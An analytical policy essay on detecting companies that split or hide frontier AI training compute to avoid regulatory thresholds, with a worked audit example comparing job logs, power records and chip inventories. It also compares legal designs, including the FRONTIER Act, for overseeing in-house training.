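A company that wanted to stay below a compute threshold could split a training run into smaller pieces. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the similar practice in banking. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes three forms. The developer could train in stages, with each job continuing from the parameters of the last. It could also train in several places at once and combine the results, or disguise training as other work.

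Their method is meant for cloud companies and rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can support frontier training.
- Providers can record the operations, network traffic and running time of each job without seeing its contents.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers can share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
- A developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months.

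The provider first checks each job against limits on total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. The suggested limit on total operations is 10^24, a hundredth of the 10^26 reporting threshold, in order to catch pieces of a larger run. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as possible training.

The provider then adds up the computation in a customer's suspicious jobs, combining those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years, the provider flags the customer for inspection. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in three years takes about 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 1,000 H100s at full speed.

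Seferis and Fist argue that this would catch all three forms. Splitting a run into stages doesn't change its speed. Disguising a run can add activity but can't remove the computing that training needs. Parts that train at the same time normally have to exchange so much data that even a 500-fold reduction would leave a visible pattern. The method would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a frontier model almost independently and combine them at the end.

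Seferis and Fist make this case by reasoning through each scenario, without an experiment, so nobody yet knows how many innocent customers the method would flag. The number could be high, because any customer with fast enough connections between its machines would count as possibly training a model. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections in order to miss fewer training runs.

### When the company would be checking itself

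Two of the five assumptions clearly still hold when the provider is also the developer. Few companies can train at the frontier, and competition gives Google as much reason as Anthropic to finish quickly. Google also has all the necessary records, but in this case it is the company under suspicion.

The assumption about identity means something different for an in-house lab, because the method adds up jobs by customer and the lab has only teams and projects, which the company can name as it likes. A regulator could treat the whole corporate group as one customer, but the method would then flag Google permanently, because the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to Google DeepMind is more than a thousand times the speed that triggers an inspection.

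The assumption that providers can share information fails when a developer trains a model on its own computers, because the developer holds all the records of the run and no outside provider is involved whose records could be compared with them. If Anthropic rents machines from Amazon and Google, each might have records of part of the run, and a regulator could combine them.

Spreading work over several accounts would therefore do little for an in-house developer. It could more easily describe the stages of one model as separate projects, perhaps in good faith, as Microsoft could have done with the specialist models behind MAI-Thinking-1. An auditor should check which saved parameters each large job loaded when it started. If a project started from an earlier model, its compute may count towards the same total as that model's.

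### Runs spread over several sites

Google trained Gemini Ultra in more than one data centre, so a meter or an inspector at one of them would have covered only part of the run. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider can easily see a run spread over its own sites because it has the records for all of them. An auditor of an in-house run should therefore start with the company-wide scheduler and check it against each site's records.

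If the company also rents machines, the auditor needs the supplier's bills as well. Suppose Meta trained part of a model in its own Ohio data centre and part on rented TPUs. The supplier could confirm the rented part but would know nothing about the Ohio part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that distributed training will let many data centres act as one, and therefore recommends tracking chips over searching for secret sites.

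### Comparing three sets of records

Suppose a company tells an auditor that it trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, using 16,000 GB200 GPUs for 41 days at 35% utilisation. The auditor has the scheduler logs, the site's power records and a chip inventory listing 20,000 GPUs. At this invented site, a busy GPU uses 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling, close to the average at Colossus 1, and an idle one uses 0.4 kilowatts. A real auditor would have to measure both.

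1. Convert the claim into GPU-hours: 16,000 × 41 × 24 is about 15.7 million.
2. Add up the run's jobs in the logs, including restarts. They should also come to about 15.7 million. Suppose the logs show another 2 million for other projects.
3. Work out what the inventory allows: 20,000 GPUs could supply 19.7 million GPU-hours in 41 days. That leaves about 1.9 million idle.
4. Calculate the electricity: 17.7 million busy hours and 1.9 million idle hours should use about 25.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

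If the meter shows 26.4 GWh, the difference is 3%, which a hot week could explain. An auditor should worry about differences large enough to change the company's legal duties. The model is already far above Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the auditor should check whether the company hid another 5 × 10^25 FLOP and passed 10^26.

At the same utilisation, that would take about 16 million more GPU-hours. The declared chips could have supplied at most 3.9 million of them, and only if the logs for the other projects were false. Even with every declared chip busy, the company would have needed about 12,000 chips that were not in the inventory. The site would have used about 18 GWh more electricity than expected, an increase of roughly 70%.

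| What the auditor finds | What it could mean | How much it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The meter shows 26.4 GWh | Extra cooling, or a slightly wrong figure for power per chip | Very little |
| The logs show 24 million GPU-hours for the run | Jobs counted twice, or chips missing from the inventory, since the listed chips could supply only 19.7 million | A lot, until the company explains it |
| The logs show the run stopped for four days, but the site's power never fell | Work missing from the logs, up to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Little for the total, but the logs are unreliable |
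| The meter shows 44 GWh | About 12,000 undeclared chips with every declared chip busy, or another large user of electricity | Enough to bring the model to about 10^26 |
| A later project started from this model's parameters | A further stage of the same model | Depends on the size of the later project |

The four-day stop shows why the auditor should compare the records day by day. The missing work would add only about 6% to the electricity total, a difference that is easy to overlook. But if 16,000 GPUs had really stopped, the site's power should have fallen from about 26 megawatts to 10.

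None of the three records establishes the utilisation. The same GPU-hours would reach 10^26 FLOP at 71%, which is well above the usual range. An auditor who assumed 50% would calculate 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP and might wrongly conclude that the company had hidden 2.1 × 10^25. Baker and colleagues warn that assuming too high a utilisation can leave an honest company unable to account for its own compute. The auditor should ask for the number of training tokens and use it to calculate the total a second way.

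The records also differ in how easily the company could change them. The utility has its own copy of the electricity data, and the auditor can compare the inventory with the chip suppliers' records, but only the company has the scheduler logs. Even if the records match for these 41 days, the company could have run another stage of training at a different site or a month later. The auditor should therefore ask for the same three records from every site with enough chips to matter, covering the period from the model's first training job to its release.

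## Choosing a rule that would cover in-house training

An auditor can compare a company's job logs with its electricity bills only if someone has the right to ask for both. No American law in force in December 2026 clearly gives an official that right for a training run. Lawmakers could create that right in four ways. They could treat a company's AI lab as a customer of its own data centres, make the owners of large clusters report them, regulate the developer directly, or separate the lab from the data centres and send in outside auditors.

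To compare these designs, suppose that four American runs each use 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the threshold in the state laws:

- Google trains a Gemini model on its own TPUs and then sells access to it.
- Anthropic trains a Claude model on chips it rents from Amazon.
- Meta trains a Muse model at its Ohio site while it has no outside tenants.
- Google trains a model that only its own engineers will ever use.

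### Treating the lab as a customer

Egan and Heim suggested this in 2023, in a short passage on what "compute provider" should mean. They wanted the definition to leave room for in-house computing that could exceed the threshold, and thought it "could be desirable" for large technology companies to monitor their internal use and keep records as a cloud provider would. They called for more research on the idea. A year later, Heim and colleagues wrote more firmly that a developer should not be able to avoid the rules by classifying its use as internal or by failing to name itself as a customer.

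Neither paper drafts the rule. Changing the definition of "customer" would achieve little by itself, because Egan and Heim's providers would report only customers that match a high-risk profile, and Google's lab never would. A rule that told officials anything would need at least five parts:

1. A company counts as a provider if it controls enough linked accelerators to exceed the compute threshold, even if it sells no computing power.
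2. Any team, subsidiary or outside company that uses those accelerators counts as a customer.
3. Internal customers skip the identity check. Data centre staff instead record the project, the model it started from, the chips, the dates and the FLOP.
4. The company tells the government when a project reaches 50% of the threshold, and again at 80%.
5. A named manager outside the lab signs the record, and the company keeps it for a fixed period. Some governments already make communications companies retain customer information in this way.

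This version covers all four runs, because the duty begins when somebody uses the chips. It includes Meta only because of the first part. Complying should also cost little, since the companies already schedule and count these jobs.

Google would still be checking itself, but a signed and dated record gives an investigator something to test later and an employee something specific to contradict. A manager may also be less willing to sign a false figure than to leave one out. If nobody outside the company ever looks at the records, though, their accuracy will depend on the company's honesty.

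### Making cluster owners report

The United States briefly had a reporting rule that covered owners of large computing clusters. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These companies had to report their training activities, their security measures, who held the model's parameters and the results of red-team tests. Anybody who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

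The order defined a large cluster as machines in one data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The definition applied whether or not the owner rented the machines out. After a pilot survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in September 2024 to make both kinds of report quarterly. The proposal kept the figure of 10^20 and raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

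Anyone reviving the idea should set the cluster threshold below 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that level takes about 101,000 H100s, or 40,000 of the GB200 GPUs that Microsoft uses. The 16,000 GPUs that pre-trained MAI-Base-2 can perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so a cluster of that size would not have needed a report. Yet at 35% utilisation it could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 83 days. A company could therefore have trained a model above the developer threshold without having to report its cluster.

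A better method is to base the threshold on the training run it should cover. To perform 10^26 FLOP within six months at 35% utilisation, a cluster needs a peak speed of about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so a threshold of 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second would catch most clusters that matter. That is equivalent to about 20,000 H100s, which would rent for about $77 million a month at the price per GPU in Anthropic's original deal with SpaceX, so reporting would add little to the owner's costs.

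The 2023 wording could also miss a run spread over several data centres, like Gemini Ultra's, if each cluster fell below the limit. BIS's November 2026 rule on chips abroad avoids this by counting linked data centres together, and a domestic rule could do the same. A domestic rule should also place the duty on whoever controls the machines, since a financing company may hold the legal title.

The main objection is that a report on a cluster would not show who trains models on it or how many. For our four cases, officials would receive three nearly identical reports, from Google, Amazon and Meta, each giving the cluster's location and size. They would not learn that Anthropic was using Amazon's chips, or that Google was training two models. The reports would be more useful if owners also listed everyone who used more than a certain share of the cluster, including their own labs.

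A list of the country's most powerful clusters would also interest foreign intelligence services. But satellite images already show the biggest sites, and the government could keep the list confidential.

Cluster reports would be valuable even without details of how the clusters are used, because they are harder to fake than a description of a project. Suppliers, utilities and satellite images can all confirm that a building full of accelerators exists. The reports would give officials a list of the companies that could be training a frontier model, including ones that had never disclosed doing so.

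### Regulating the developer

Most of the bills before Congress put duties on the developer and pay no attention to who owns the computers. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The bigger the company, the more it has to do:

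| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency report at release; safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, registration, annual audit, summaries of internal risk every three months |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department |

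Counting spending as well as revenue fixes a problem with the state laws, which apply their stricter duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million a year. Reflection AI, which is due to pay SpaceX $150 million a month, would pass the spending test for a large developer in seven months, but it would still need $50 million in revenue over three years to qualify.

The bill requires some of the same information as customer screening. A large developer has to register with a new under secretary of commerce before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model. If it is privately held, it has to name everyone who owns 5% or more. Google and Anthropic would both have to register, whether they rent or own their machines.

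Officials would still not hear about a particular run before it started. The registration describes the company, and the transparency report is due at release. The quarterly summaries cover risks from using models internally and need not include compute figures. Google, Anthropic and Meta would all appear in the register, but officials could not learn from it that one of them had begun training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

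The bill would cover the unreleased Google model better than the state laws would. The licensed verifier would have to consider risks from internal use and report at least every six months to Google and the government at the same time. Google would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and the bill's co-author, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with fines of up to $10 million a day for violations.

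None of the nine sections in that summary puts a reporting or record-keeping duty on the owner of the computers. The bill comes closest in its emergency power, under which an order would bind the developer's affiliates and anyone else who knew of the order and helped the developer continue. If the Secretary suspended a Claude training run, Amazon would probably have to stop it too. But the Secretary would already have to know about the run to issue such an order.

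Another problem is that the under secretary could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it. If developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute, as Microsoft claims to have done, more developers could fall below 10^26, and only Congress could bring them back under the rule. Microsoft might not count as a frontier developer if MAI-Base-2 and its other models stay under that figure.

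The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package. Trahan has since been reworking the bill and may go ahead without him. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would also require disclosures and audits from companies whose AI systems largely develop their own successors (recursive self-improvement). That would help with oversight of in-house models, because a company may well keep such a model to itself.

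The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as transparency and auditing, so New York probably couldn't require developers to report the start date and compute of each training run. Trahan's version would instead override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

The other proposals approach the developer in different ways:

- Senator Mark Warner's draft SAFE AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process for testing and verifying models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also ban software designed to get around a model's safety controls.
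- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers above 10^26 operations submit to Energy Department tests before deployment. They would have to hand over code, training data and parameters on request, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains.
- Senate negotiators have also discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, reports Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
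- Anthropic's own draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

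Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give officials the most information about a model, because they could calculate its training compute from the developer's own files. The bill's main sanction is withholding permission to deploy the model, which matters less to a company that never planned to release it.

As described in these accounts, none of the proposals gives the owner of the computers a duty of its own. An older bill, S. 5616, which lapsed when the U.S. Congress ended its term in January 2025, would have covered more than developers. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, chips and infrastructure as a service. But the infrastructure category would probably have left out a company like Meta, which has no cloud customers.

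The cost of developer rules depends on the tier. A transparency report is cheap, but a permanent outside verifier with access to staff and systems is expensive. The main objection is that officials would depend on the developer to tell them when it had passed the threshold. Supporters can reply that Google knows its own compute better than anyone, and that the fines are large enough to discourage lying. That reply holds for deliberate lies, provided someone has a reasonable chance of detecting them.

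### Separating the lab, or auditing it

A law separating cloud businesses from AI development, like the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's draft, would turn Google's in-house training run into a rented one like Anthropic's. The government would not learn about the run through separation alone, because no American rule requires a supplier to screen or report domestic customers. Congress would need to pass a second law requiring that, and the first would still not cover Meta, which has no cloud business.

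A forced sale would be extremely disruptive and could take years. Google, for example, designs its TPUs and its models together. Officials who only want to know about training runs have less disruptive options.

One of those options is an outside audit, such as the FRONTIER Act's annual audit, which would check whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer could not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The licensed verifier of a very large developer would have broader access, including to records, staff and systems.

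That access would work better for in-house training than for rented training. Google keeps its own data centre logs, so the verifier could ask for them. When Anthropic rents from Amazon, Amazon keeps the most independent logs, and the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives does not appear to give the verifier any right to them. An audit rule should therefore also cover suppliers.

Neither check is designed to count compute. The simplest fix is to have the developer state how much compute each large model used, broken down by stage, and require the auditor to confirm that statement against the job logs and the site's electricity records. The developer would do most of the work by preparing the statement.

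Critics of audits point out that the company pays the auditor and that there are too few qualified auditors. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses these concerns. The government would license the verifiers, could revoke a licence if a verifier missed serious failures, and could order a fresh assessment at any time to test earlier findings. But the Act would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for willful misconduct, which removes one reason to be careful. Audits also check training that has already happened, so an audit would confirm Gemini's compute months after the run had ended.

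### The four runs compared

| Design | Google, own machines | Anthropic, rented machines | Meta, no cloud business | Google, never released | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab as customer | Covered, from Google's records | Covered, from Amazon's records | Covered only if companies that sell nothing count as providers | Covered | Low |
| Cluster reports, as in 2023 | Cluster only | Cluster only, and Amazon reports it | Cluster only | Cluster only | Low |
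| FRONTIER Act, July text | Company covered, but no notice of the run | Same as Google | Same as Google | No notice of the run, but a published, redacted assessment that covers internal risk | Moderate to high, depending on size |
| Separating lab and cloud | Covered if a second law requires domestic screening | Already separate, but needs the same second law | Not covered | Same as a released model | Very high |
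| Outside audit of compute | Covered afterwards | Covered afterwards, if the auditor can see Amazon's records | Covered afterwards | Covered afterwards | Moderate |

No single design both warns officials early and lets them check the warning. The best rule would combine three of the designs and leave out separation.

The rule should mainly require developers to notify the government before any training run expected to exceed the threshold, regardless of who owns the computers or how the company plans to use the model. If lawmakers will accept only one new duty, it should be this one, because it is the only way to learn about all four runs in time. Whoever controls a large cluster should also report its size and main users every quarter. An outside auditor should check a sample of the notices against the job logs, which the company would have to keep for five years.

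The cluster reports let an official do a rough check without a site visit. Suppose a company reports one cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. In a 90-day quarter at 35% utilisation, the cluster could perform about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company has also reported a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP that quarter, only about 7 × 10^25 remains, which is too little for a second run above 10^26.

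For a company with three times as many chips, about 6 × 10^26 would remain, enough for several undeclared runs. The official would need the list of users to find out what the other chips were doing, and for Google or Meta they would probably need the auditor as well. The check on size alone therefore works best for newer and smaller developers, which officials also know least about.

Congress could add all of this to the FRONTIER Act with fairly little extra work, since the bill already creates a register, a secure way to file reports and an office to read them. Congress would have to write the new duties into the bill itself, because the under secretary's power to make rules is narrow. The next Congress may be more willing, as Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. But President Trump can veto its bills, and Crowell & Moring's lawyers consider the scope and timing of any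 AI law uncertain.
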